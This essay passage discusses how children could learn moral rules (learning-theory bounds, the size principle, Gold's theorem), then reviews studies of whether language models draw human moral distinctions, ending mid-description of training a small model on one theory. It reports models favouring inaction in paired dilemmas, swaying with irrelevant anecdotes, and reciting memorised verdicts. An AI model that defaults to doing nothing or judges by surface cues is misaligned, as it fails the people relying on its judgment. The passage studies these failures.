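Suppose a child could describe any act by answering ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone got hurt, whether the agent meant it and whether the victim had agreed. There would be 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of act. If a moral rule can be any way of sorting these into forbidden and permitted, there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

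Suppose the child has learned the right verdict on 1,000 of the 1,024 kinds. More than 16 million rules still fit those verdicts. For each of the 24 remaining kinds, half of these rules forbid it and half permit it, so a child who considered the rules equally likely could only guess.

Any learner who goes beyond the data needs an inductive bias, and better memory or logic can't replace it. Nativists and empiricists agree that children have such a bias, but disagree about whether it is specific to morality.

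### What a simple bias is worth

One possible bias is to consider only conjunctions, which are rules that forbid an act if it meets every condition on a list. Mikhail's five-element definition of battery has this form. A conjunction can require each feature, require its absence or ignore it, so ten features allow 3^10 = 59,049 conjunctions.

Learning theory has a formula for how many random examples are enough to choose among a finite set of rules:

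m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of rules the learner considers, ε is the share of new cases the learner may get wrong, and δ is the acceptable risk of learning a rule that errs more often than that. A rule that is wrong about more than a share ε of cases fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits by luck is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

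The table uses ε = δ = 0.05, so the learner has at least a 95% chance of finding a rule that is right about at least 95% of cases.

| Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, ten features | 2^1,024 | 14,256 |
| Conjunctions, ten features | 59,049 | 280 |
| Conjunctions with another conjunction as an exception, ten features | at most 3.5 billion | 500 |
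| Conjunctions, 100 features | about 5 × 10^47 | 2,258 |

These numbers of examples are sufficient, but a learner may need fewer. The number for unrestricted rules is too high, since it is larger than the number of kinds of act. If all kinds were equally common, a learner would on average see 95% of them in about 3,100 random examples. But that learner would be memorizing verdicts, while one who considers only conjunctions can judge most kinds of act without having seen them.

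A bias can also rule out the correct rule. Mikhail's deontic rules forbid battery unless it is justified by the principle of double effect, which has four conditions. A learner who considered only plain conjunctions could never find such a rule. If each condition is one of the ten features, allowing each rule one exception solves this problem and raises the number of examples needed only from 280 to 500.

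Nothing about this bias is moral. Someone learning which mushrooms are edible would benefit from it just as much.

The formula assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, so it doesn't settle the matter in favor of empiricists. Children don't face trolley cases at nursery school, and a rule could be right about 95% of what happens there but wrong about every trolley case. To explain how people judge such unusual cases, an empiricist has to say why they learn one rule rather than another that works equally well at nursery school.

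### The narrowest rule that fits

A child who hears "don't take her bear" might conclude that taking toys is forbidden, or that everyone must also stop others from taking them. Nearly every scolding for taking a toy fits both rules. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) proposed that people choose between such rules by the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. Under this principle, when several hypotheses fit the evidence and one lies inside another, the smallest is the most probable.

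May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with a friend who owns dice with six to ten sides. She picks one at random, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than five. Any of the dice could do that, but it would be a strange coincidence if the die had ten sides. The six-sided die is (10/6)^12, or about 459, times as likely as the ten-sided die to produce that exact series of rolls.

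If each example is drawn at random from the cases a hypothesis covers, the probability of n consistent examples under a hypothesis covering |h| cases is (1/|h|)^n. Suppose a narrow rule against doing harm covers four kinds of case, and a broad rule against both doing and allowing harm covers those four and four more. The child first considers the two rules equally likely, then sees three violations, all cases of doing harm. The probability of this evidence is (1/4)^3 = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/8)^3 = 1/512 under the broad one. The narrow rule is now eight times as likely, so its probability is 8/9. After five such examples, it is 32/33.

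So the learner can come to distinguish doing harm from allowing it, even though nobody has ever said that allowing harm is all right. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, this kind of inference is too hard for a general learner.

Young children do seem to reason this way about words. The philosopher Theresa Lopez, who worked on the 2016 paper, describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word for a Dalmatian. Children who heard it applied to one Dalmatian extended it to dogs in general, while those who heard it applied to three used it only for Dalmatians. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) suggests that children could learn the difference between actions and omissions in the same way, for instance if adults scold a child more for taking a cookie from someone than for not sharing one.

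This depends on what adults choose to scold. Suppose a family follows the broad rule, but 90% of the parents' scoldings are about actions because they notice actions more readily than omissions. For a child who allowed for this, three scoldings about actions would raise the probability of the narrow rule only from 50% to 58%, and it would take 20 to reach 8/9. A child who didn't allow for it would soon be confident of the wrong rule. The reliability of the size principle therefore depends on how accurate the learner's assumptions are about how the examples came about.

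### Made-up rules and real parents

Nichols and colleagues taught people unfamiliar rules through examples of violations. *Learning social rules* (2016), a post on the blog Judgment Misguided that critically discusses their paper, describes the main result. When every example was about someone causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to other actions and other outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome. They treated omissions as violations only if the examples had included omissions.

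This fits the size principle, but the participants needed only one example of someone intentionally causing the outcome to conclude that the rule was about actions. With the numbers above, a single example should raise the probability of the narrow rule only to 2/3. People apparently expect rules to be about actions before they see any evidence, and a nativist could say that this expectation is innate.

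Ayars and Nichols proposed in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) that people learn the bias toward act-based rules. Most rules that people encounter are about what they do, so they come to expect the same of new rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of generalization an overhypothesis. If you have opened several bags of marbles and found that each contained only one color, a single blue marble from a new bag is enough to convince you that the rest are blue. Similarly, if nine out of ten rules that a person knows are about actions, that person would start with odds of nine to one in favor of the narrow, act-based rule. One example would double the odds to 18 to one, or a probability of about 95%.

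The explanation works, but the one-example result doesn't favor it over an innate bias, since both predict that adults will draw the same conclusion from one example. The two accounts differ about people who grew up with unusually many rules about what they must not let happen. If the expectation is learned from experience, these people should have a weaker one or none.

The rural Maya community that Abarbanell and Hauser studied might allow a fairly direct test of Nichols's account, since people there judged harmful omissions about as bad as harmful actions. If Nichols is right, recordings of Tseltal-speaking parents there should contain more scoldings for things children failed to do than recordings from homes where people judge harmful actions to be worse.

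In *Rational Rules* (2021), his book on moral learning, Nichols uses recordings of adults talking with children, along with everyday observation, to argue that children often hear only about what they themselves should or shouldn't do, and rarely about stopping others from doing what is forbidden. Such evidence should lead a learner to the narrow rule.

But the recordings are less helpful to another of Nichols's claims, that parents mostly teach rules by stating them. He thinks "it would be a sadistic parent" who made a child discover them through punishment alone. Wright and Bartsch's analysis of such conversations, cited in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023), suggests that young children rarely get explicit instruction about moral rules. When they do, it is usually something like "no!" or "don't!" This marks an act as a violation, which is what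 the size principle requires, but the child still has to work out the rule.

Partington and colleagues also tested children, which matters because adults come to an experiment with decades of moral experience. They showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight examples of people breaking a new rule. The rule-breakers all belonged to one of two unfamiliar groups, and participants judged whether the rule applied only to that group or to others too. Many real rules are similarly narrow. For example, only cashiers may take money from the register, and the anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers.

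Adults and seven- to eight-year-olds took the statistical evidence into account. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everybody regardless of the evidence, though their free comments showed some sensitivity to it. This is awkward for an empiricist, because a way of learning that children first use at seven can't explain what they already know at four. The Dalmatian experiment suggests that much younger children can make this sort of inference, but perhaps not yet about rules for groups of people.

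Both adults and children also applied the rules more widely than a Bayesian model with no initial preference predicted, so the size principle can't be their only inductive bias. Partington and colleagues take the results as evidence against an automatic tribal bias, since people leaned toward including outsiders rather than excluding them. The results don't show where that leaning comes from.

### Can it produce double effect?

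The size principle might also seem to explain the distinction between means and side effects. May compares a child who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion with one who sets off a fire alarm and makes a classmate cry as a side effect. Intentional harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a learner who has only seen scoldings for intentional harm should infer a rule against intentional harm alone.

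However, a rule against intentional harm alone is less strict than the principle of double effect. It would allow any side effect, including a classmate's tears when a child sets off the alarm for fun. Double effect allows a harmful side effect only if a greater good outweighs it and there is no better option.

Adults do blame people for side effects and omissions; May mentions unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. A child who hears such complaints should conclude that the rule covers more than intentional harm. But then the size principle no longer gives the child a reason to treat means and side effects differently. To learn the difference, the child would again need rare, matched examples in which a greater good excused a harmful side effect but didn't excuse an equally bad harm used as a means.

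A more promising approach for empiricists is to explain the distinction by how people understand intentions, as Cushman and Young did. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) built a mathematical model of this in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*. The model assumes that the agent chooses the plan with the best expected result. A result counts as intended if leaving it out of the agent's decision would change which plan is best.

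In Bystander, the person at the switch would still turn the train if nobody were on the side track, so hitting the man there is a side effect. In Loop Track, turning the train would be pointless without the collision, so the person intends the collision, though not the man's death. Mikhail reaches the same result with act trees and the concept of battery, while this model uses only causes, values and choices.

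An onlooker doesn't know what the agent values, so the model starts with a low probability that the agent wants anyone dead and updates it by Bayes' rule. Mikhail's presumption of innocence is then an ordinary estimate, which people could learn by living among others who rarely want to kill anyone. The model also predicts when people should drop the presumption. Participants who read about someone turning a train away from one stranger and onto two tended to infer that the agent wanted to kill the two, and judged the act impermissible. When the one person was the agent's brother, they inferred that the agent believed loved ones matter more, and judged the act permissible.

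Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about 11 such cases, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on the tracks. The model's permissibility score gave 80% of the weight to the inferred intention and 20% to the difference between lives saved and lost. Its predictions correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with the average answers. The model had five adjustable settings, which makes the close fit less impressive, although a version with three did nearly as well (0.95). All 11 cases used an ordinary side track, so the experiment didn't test whether people distinguish Bystander from Loop Track.

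The model also doesn't learn that it is wrong to harm someone intentionally, because its designers built that in. But it shows how Cushman and Young's single principle could be enough for a child who already understands plans.

### Learning how much other people count

Morality also involves deciding whose interests come first, and a child can't learn the answer for each person separately. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models a learner who watches other people's choices and infers the principles behind them. The model's six principles concern oneself, relatives, one's own group, all people, people with whom one exchanges favors, and members of a wider cooperative community.

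Everyone gives each principle a weight. How much a person values someone else is the sum of the weights of the principles that connect them, plus any personal feeling. If Anna's weight is 0.4 for relatives and 0.1 for all people, a cousin she has never met would count for 0.5, as long as no other principle applies. A learner who had worked out Anna's weights from how she treats her sister could predict how she would treat the cousin.

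This makes learning much easier. The simulations had 20 people, so there were 380 values for how much each person valued each of the others, but the learner only had to estimate six weights per person. It also assumed that members of the same group tend to have similar weights, so watching one member provided information about the rest.

The learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 different choices. Most were made by relatives or members of its own group, as they would be for a real child. Its estimates for these people were soon good, but those for the other group remained quite uncertain. A child who noticed 20 choices a day would see 500 in under a month. However, the simulated learner was given how much each option would help or harm everyone involved, which real children often have to guess.

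The learner then sets its own weights, partly by copying those of people it cares about and partly by making the weights fit its own feelings. For example, someone who comes to love one member of a despised group may start to value the whole group more. When a quarter of the learners in each generation became attached to a randomly chosen person, a society that had mainly favored relatives and its own group came to favor the impartial principles after three generations, but there was very little change when 5% did.

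Dwyer argued that children's moral abilities go beyond what their environment supplies. In these simulations, a general tendency to make one's values consistent led learners to weights that hardly anyone in earlier generations had held. So a moral grammar isn't the only possible explanation for a gap between what adults teach and what children come to believe.

But these are simulations, with no human participants. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues adapted the approach to learn from human judgments, with self-driving cars in mind. The 2017 model also partly agrees with nativism. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues think the capacity and inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare are part of a universal human core, so children don't have to infer them. They compare learning the weights to setting the parameters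 of a grammar. The model contains no prohibitions such as the one on battery, although they suggest that later versions could include some.

### The learner who gets corrected

Linguists have a mathematical reason to doubt that children could learn a grammar without innate help. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that hears the sentences of a language one at a time, in any order, and guesses after each one which language it is. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess after that.

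Suppose the possible languages include every finite set of sentences, plus one infinite language that contains them all. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language in such a collection from correct sentences alone. To succeed when the infinite language is the right one, the learner has to guess it at some point. But the sentences heard so far might be the entire language. The guess would then be too broad, and no later sentence could reveal the mistake, because every one would also belong to the infinite language.

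The result changes if someone also tells the learner which strings of words are not sentences. The learner can then go through a list of candidate languages and move on whenever the evidence contradicts its current guess. It eventually reaches the right one for a very wide range of languages.

Moral learners are closer to this second situation, since parents correct children's behavior far more than their grammar. Adults also learn from the outcomes of their choices. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025), 2,328 people faced a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one option and cost–benefit reasoning favored the other. Participants saw the consequences of each choice before making the next, and over 13 choices they shifted toward whichever approach had been producing better results.

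A scolded child learns that something was wrong, but not always which feature of the act made it wrong. Silence is even harder to interpret, since the parents may approve or may not have been looking. Partington and colleagues point out that children often have to work out where a rule doesn't apply without anyone telling them. A child who wrongly believed that all side effects were forbidden might just be unusually careful and never get corrected.

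Gold's theorem is a weaker argument for innate moral knowledge than it might appear. It allows the sentences to come in any order, however misleading. A learner who can assume the examples are a fair sample can treat the absence of certain examples as evidence, as the size principle does. And if there are only finitely many candidate rules, as with ten yes-or-no features, Gold's problem doesn't arise even if no one corrects the learner. But Gold's learner, unlike a child, has unlimited time, so the theorem also can't show that children learn morality quickly enough.

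### What does the learner start with?

Nativists reasonably reply that in all these models, the programmer or theorist has already supplied much of what the learner needs. The learner in the size principle example compares a rule against doing harm with a rule against doing or allowing it. To consider either rule, it must already have concepts of action, harm and prohibition. Nichols explains how a learner could choose between such rules, but not where it gets those concepts.

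Research on infants illustrates how much can depend on the choice of hypotheses. Infants in these studies may hear made-up three-syllable words in which the first two syllables are the same and the last is always "di." With ten syllables to choose from, 100 possible words begin with a repeated syllable, 100 end in "di," and ten do both. A learner using the size principle will choose the combined rule because it covers the fewest words. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* points out that a Bayesian model by Frank and Tenenbaum succeeds in this way only if the combined rule is among its hypotheses. An infant who couldn't represent that rule couldn't use the size principle to select it.

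The reply shows that the learner isn't a blank slate. But a moral nativist needs the starting concepts to be specifically moral, and people also use the concepts of cause and intention when they aren't judging anyone. The concept of harm doesn't seem specifically moral either, since children can understand that a storm or a dog has hurt someone without thinking that anyone did wrong.

Prohibition is a better candidate, because a description of causes and intentions doesn't include the idea that you mustn't do something. Yet children also apply this idea to board games and to where people sit at snack time. Nichols argues that people are built to follow rules of all kinds, and that this partly explains why they follow moral ones. If so, there might be an innate capacity for rules that isn't specific to morality.

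It is harder to tell whether the conditions about consent and justification are learned or innate. A child can learn that borrowing a bike is fine if you asked first, but Mikhail's definition of battery also covers consent nobody has expressed, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. Empiricists still have to explain how people come to consider such a condition at all, while nativists have to explain why it should be innate rather than learned from the many situations in which permission matters.

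A nativist might also object that the child has too many features to choose from, and ask why the child would consider intention rather than the color of the agent's shirt or the day of the week. The bound partly answers this. Going from ten features to 100 raises the number of examples that would be enough to learn a conjunction from 280 to 2,258, an increase of only about eightfold. Irrelevant features slow the learner down but don't make learning hopeless. They do more damage if they always occur together with the relevant ones, as when every child who grabs a toy also makes someone cry.

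Some of what Mikhail builds into the grammar may be learnable too, such as the principle that anything the rules don't forbid is permissible. Nichols argues that people can infer this principle from how others teach them. If a swimming teacher tells a class not to run and not to dive in the shallow end, the children can reasonably assume that they may float on their backs, because a helpful teacher would have told them if they couldn't. If the teacher instead lists the only things they may do, they should assume that everything else is forbidden. Because adults usually teach by listing what is forbidden, children would come to expect that anything not forbidden is allowed.

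So far, though, Nichols has explained fairly general features of rules, such as whether they cover omissions, whom they apply to and what they leave open. The system Mikhail describes also contains self-defense, reasonable mistakes, the duty to rescue and the prohibition on taking unreasonable risks. Statistical learning might account for these too, but showing that a learner could in principle acquire a rule doesn't show that children acquire it that way from the evidence they have. The nativist argument requires only that children are very unlikely to learn the rules this way.

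*Learning social rules* raises a different doubt, about whether this is the right kind of learning. When people know what a rule is for, they can extend it to new cases by asking what would serve the same purpose, and they can notice loopholes. Someone who thinks the rule against hurting others exists to keep people safe has a reason to apply it to omissions, even if every example was about an action. Under the size principle, those examples would instead favor a narrower rule that covers only actions. People could judge new cases in either way without a moral grammar, and they may well use both. For instance, they might learn a narrow rule as children and later decide that it makes no sense.

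May suggests another test of Nichols's account, which is whether an artificial system can learn moral rules under the conditions children learn in. If it can't, that might be evidence against the account.

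## Do language models draw the distinctions that people draw?

Language models are the obvious artificial systems on which to test May's idea. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. They don't program in a prohibition of battery or a principle of double effect, so its responses to moral cases must come from its training. Unlike a child, it gets far more text than a child could ever hear, and it has no physical experiences such as being knocked over. But experimenters can give it stories that weren't in its training data and vary them as they do for people.

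If a model had rules like Mikhail's, its verdict should change when a harm becomes a means instead of a side effect, but not when a ferry replaces the train in the scenario.

### Agreeing with people

Early researchers mostly tested whether models gave the same verdicts as people. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described Delphi, a language model they had trained on a large collection of human moral judgments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) accept that Delphi captures common moral intuitions well, but they don't think this amounts to reasoning, since a machine that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes. They also describe a 2022 study in which Albrecht and colleagues found models that scored above humans on a set of ethics questions, then flipped the models' verdicts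 by rewording the questions without changing their moral content.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, studied factors closer to those in Mikhail's grammar. They took 62 moral stories from four papers in which psychologists had varied such factors, including whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether the agent used personal force, whether the agent moved the threat or the victim, whether the victim would have been harmed anyway, and whether the agent stood to benefit. For each story, 25 people said whether the act was permissible. Nie and colleagues labeled a story "yes" if more than 60% of them called the act permissible, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise.

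GPT-4 matched the human label for 41.9% of the stories, more than any other model Nie and colleagues tested, and Delphi matched it for 22.6%. Both scores are lower than the 46.8% that a program would have got by always answering "ambiguous", since people were split over 29 of the 62 stories. GPT-4 did better on the stories where people mostly agreed. Given one story where people judged the action permissible and one where they didn't, it would have ranked the two correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nie and colleagues also estimated how much each factor influenced the answers, and the estimates for models were quite different from those for people.

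Later models agree with people more often, though they were tested on different dilemmas. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared the answers of models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 with people's quick verdicts on 100 dilemmas, and found 62% to 88% agreement.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Bystander and Footbridge appear in many articles, textbooks and forum posts, often along with the percentage of people who approve. A model can therefore give the usual verdicts from memory. This problem is called contamination, which means that the training text already contained the test questions or close copies of them. Replacing the train with another runaway object doesn't help much, because anyone who has read about trolleys can recognize the puzzle.

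Contamination also makes a model's explanations hard to use as evidence. People in the trolley experiments mostly drew the distinction between means and side effects without being able to state it. A model trained on the philosophical literature could do the reverse, stating the principle of double effect correctly while its verdicts depended on something else. In Mikhail's terms, its express principles would reflect what it had read and would be poor evidence of its operative principles.

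Another difficulty is that researchers often report how strongly a model's answers correlate with people's, and a high correlation can hide a failure to draw the distinctions people draw. In Mikhail's six trolley cases, approval rates run from 10% for Footbridge to 90% for Bystander. A model could match the human percentages for those two cases but ignore the distinction between means and side effects in the other four, giving 55% for both Loop Track and Man-in-Front and 52.5% for both Drop Man and Collapse Bridge. Its answers would still have a correlation of 0.92 with people's. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Grizzard and colleagues that found large and stable biases in ChatGPT's moral judgments even where they correlated highly with people's.

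A more informative test is to change one thing in a story and see whether the model's answer shifts as people's answers do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with 22 models and 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, to describe someone's suffering vividly, or to replace a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

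People's answers shifted in the same direction as the models', but for somewhat different reasons. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, replacing the stranger had the largest effect (12.2 points) and spelling out the benefits had the smallest (8.3 points), whereas most models reacted most strongly to the benefits. The models that agreed best with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of them and OpenHermes, a much smaller model, on only 35%, yet OpenHermes's shifts tracked people's more closely for two of the three changes. Correlations across 20 dilemmas are very noisy, so that comparison could easily come out differently with another 20. But agreeing with people's verdicts clearly doesn't guarantee that a model reaches them for the same reasons.

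### Noor's park

Sauter and Schirmer didn't vary whether a harm was a means, but Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues did in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024). Their design suits the question best. They began with a diagram of causes and effects instead of a story. In one version of the diagram, the action causes the harm and the harm brings about the good result, so the harm is a means. In the other, the action causes both separately, so the harm is a side effect. They also varied whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to stop someone else from causing it. This makes eight versions of every story.

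GPT-4 then filled in the details. In one story, an architect named Noor can renovate a city park, which will temporarily deprive residents of a place they love. In the omission version, a colleague is going to renovate the park and Noor doesn't prevent it. The full collection has 50 scenarios and 400 items, which would be tedious to write by hand. None of the scenarios involves a trolley.

Fränken and colleagues tested ten of the scenarios (80 items) on 100 people, who rated how permissible the act was and whether the agent intended the harm. GPT-4 rated each item 20 times and Claude 2.1 five times. The table shows how each factor changed people's ratings. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, so their relative sizes matter more than their absolute values.

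| Change in the story | Effect on people's permissibility ratings | Effect on people's intention ratings | Did the two models' permissibility ratings change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means, not a side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 | Yes, lower |
| Harm is avoidable, not inevitable | −0.24 | +0.33 | Yes, lower |
| Agent acts instead of failing to prevent | +0.08 | +0.03 | No clear change |

In stories about parks and clinics, both models distinguished harm used as a means from harm as a side effect in the same direction as people did. This is the best evidence that language models draw the distinction outside the famous cases. The effect is small in people too, and whether the harm was avoidable affects their judgments much more. Fränken and colleagues predicted that people would judge harmful actions more harshly than omissions, but they report no credible effect. If anything, the estimate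 leans the other way. They suspect that people see failing to stop a colleague differently from failing to stop a trolley.

The stories have a weakness, though, because they explicitly label the distinction, with the phrase "as a means to" in one version and "as a side effect of" in the other. In Mikhail's theory, working out which is which is most of the task, and his own stories leave it to the reader. A model could have learned that "as a means to" tends to come before something objectionable, and lowered its rating without representing anyone's plan. In fact, GPT-4 couldn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when it had to write both versions of a story at once, so the researchers had to ask for each version separately.

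The harms are also mild. Fränken and colleagues deliberately chose inconvenience and disappointment, because severe harm can mask the effects of other factors. But nobody in the scenario about Noor's park suffers a battery, so Mikhail's deontic rules don't apply to it. Sensitivity to means in that scenario is therefore at least as consistent with a general dislike of intended harm as with a moral grammar.

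### Saying no to both questions

Other researchers have found a large difference between actions and omissions where Fränken and colleagues found none. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported that language models have a stronger bias toward doing nothing than people have. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 13 pairs of stories in which the same outcome follows from acting in one version and from doing nothing in the other.

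Lee and colleagues built 218 such pairs. In one, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first version asks whether you will tell your friend, who is waiting for your word, to kill it. In the second, your friend will kill the deer unless you intervene, and the question is whether you will. Someone who thinks the deer should die quickly would answer yes and then no, while someone who thinks it should live would answer no and then yes. Answering no to both means choosing not to intervene, whether or not the deer is killed.

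| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

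The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model answered no to both less often. These percentages are not typical, because Lee and colleagues selected the pairs. They had a language model play five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only the cases on which those characters consistently favored opposite outcomes. On average, the eight models answered no to both in about 30% of the selected pairs, compared with 17% of a random sample of all the usable pairs.

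Answering "no" also means doing nothing in every question, so a model that preferred the word "no" would be indistinguishable from one that preferred inaction. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in half of the cases would help.

Cushman and colleagues found that people follow an action principle, judging a harmful act to be worse than an equally harmful omission. A preference for inaction, even if real, is not quite the same thing. Lee and colleagues asked what to do, while Mikhail's rules are about what is permissible. If killing the deer and leaving it alone are both permissible, advising against intervention each time is not inconsistent. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

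Prompts that made models consider moral principles before answering reduced the double refusals. But a lower rate could come with more cases of saying yes to both, which is no more consistent.

### Details that shouldn't matter

A moral grammar should also ignore irrelevant details, such as whether the options in Hank's case are called A and B or 1 and 2. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave models dilemmas about self-driving cars and changed only the labels in the prompt. Even very subtle changes could reverse conclusions about what a model prefers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites several audits with similar results, including a 2026 paper by van Nuenen and Sachdeva on the fragility of moral judgment in language models. In these audits, small changes to the order,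 wording, labels or point of view of the answers could affect what models said.

Shaw and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and three small models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B) by putting short, irrelevant anecdotes before moral questions. The anecdotes described things such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a bad smell.

An unpleasant anecdote lowered Llama's probability of choosing the right action by an average of 29.7 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. At least 20 points of that drop must have come from simply having extra text before the question, because an unpleasant anecdote lowered the probability by at most nine points more than a neutral one in any of the models. The anecdote's mood mattered much more when models judged other people's behavior. An unpleasant anecdote raised Gemma's probability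 of calling an everyday act wrong by 48 points compared with no anecdote and by 53 points compared with a neutral one.

People don't seem nearly this easy to sway. Landy and Goodwin combined experiments on disgust unrelated to the act being judged, and found that it had a small effect on moral judgments at best. The measures differ, but it's hard to imagine a bad smell making half of a group change its mind about whether an ordinary act is wrong.

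Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Letting Qwen reason before answering didn't help much either, but its reasoning suggested why it was failing. After an anecdote about a messy roommate, Qwen wrote that the user might be in a bad mood and factored this into what the user was likely to do. It was predicting a character's behavior instead of judging what was right, which is a natural failure for models that learn by predicting text.

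GPT-4.1 consistently shifted less than the small models. Shaw and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to larger ones.

### Picking out what matters

In Mikhail's model, a reader has to infer that a battery occurred from a story that never mentions one. Kilov and colleagues tested a broader version of this skill. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, to identify the morally relevant features of a story, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Ordinary people did the same tasks, and then hundreds of other people compared pairs of answers without being asked for their own verdicts.

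On 12 stories from published research, three of them from Fränken and colleagues' collection, every model did at least as well as the human participants on all five tasks. Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new stories without morally loaded words and with the kind of irrelevant details found in real situations. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the human participants at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated 41% chance of beating the human answer in a comparison. The other three models and a group of professional philosophers did about as well as the human participants.

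The new stories were unfamiliar and also contained more irrelevant detail, so either change could have caused the reversal, although it looks like contamination. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because Kilov and colleagues used the best of several human answers to each story but the first answer from each model.

Lazar, who worked on that study, has since argued that pessimism about models has gone too far. Zhu and Lazar reexamined MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers wrote lists of points that a good analysis should cover. Leading models had covered only about 60% to 75% of these points when they discussed the dilemmas freely. Zhu and Lazar thought this test was unfair, since nobody discussing a dilemma mentions everything relevant, so they asked the models to write lists, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists covered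 83.6% of the philosophers' points, GPT-5.4's covered 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89.0%.

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' points were too specific, which broke the benchmark's instructions. GPT-5.4 rewrote these points in more general terms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The average score for free discussion then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores underrated the models, but their own results suggest that the revised measures are too easy. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. After the rewriting, the tiny Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. With scores this close, the test isn't measuring much of what separates the two models. Gemma 3 4B is also the model whose verdicts swung by about 50 points after an unpleasant anecdote, so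 a model can evidently list the right considerations without being guided by them.

Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and explicit analysis, and accept that models may still fail in messier settings. Their claim also leaves Mikhail's question open, because a model may well write "consider whether anyone is being used as a means" for every dilemma, whether or not the distinction affects its verdicts. Researchers would have to change the harm from a means to a side effect and ask the model again to find out.

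### Training a model on one moral theory

Researchers can also try to teach a model a moral principle and test how well it applies the principle to new cases. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to judge dilemmas as a utilitarian, a deontologist (someone who judges by duties and prohibitions) or a virtue ethicist would. Claude Sonnet 4 had identified which of two actions each theory favored in 680 dilemmas. An and Du kept the 171 on which the theories disagreed, used 119 for the main training and held back 50 for testing.

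During training, the model wrote four answers at a time to each dilemma. An answer earned three points for choosing the action that fit the theory and lost one point for choosing the other action. It could earn up to two more points for using words typical of the theory. The method then made the model more likely to produce answers like the higher-scoring ones.

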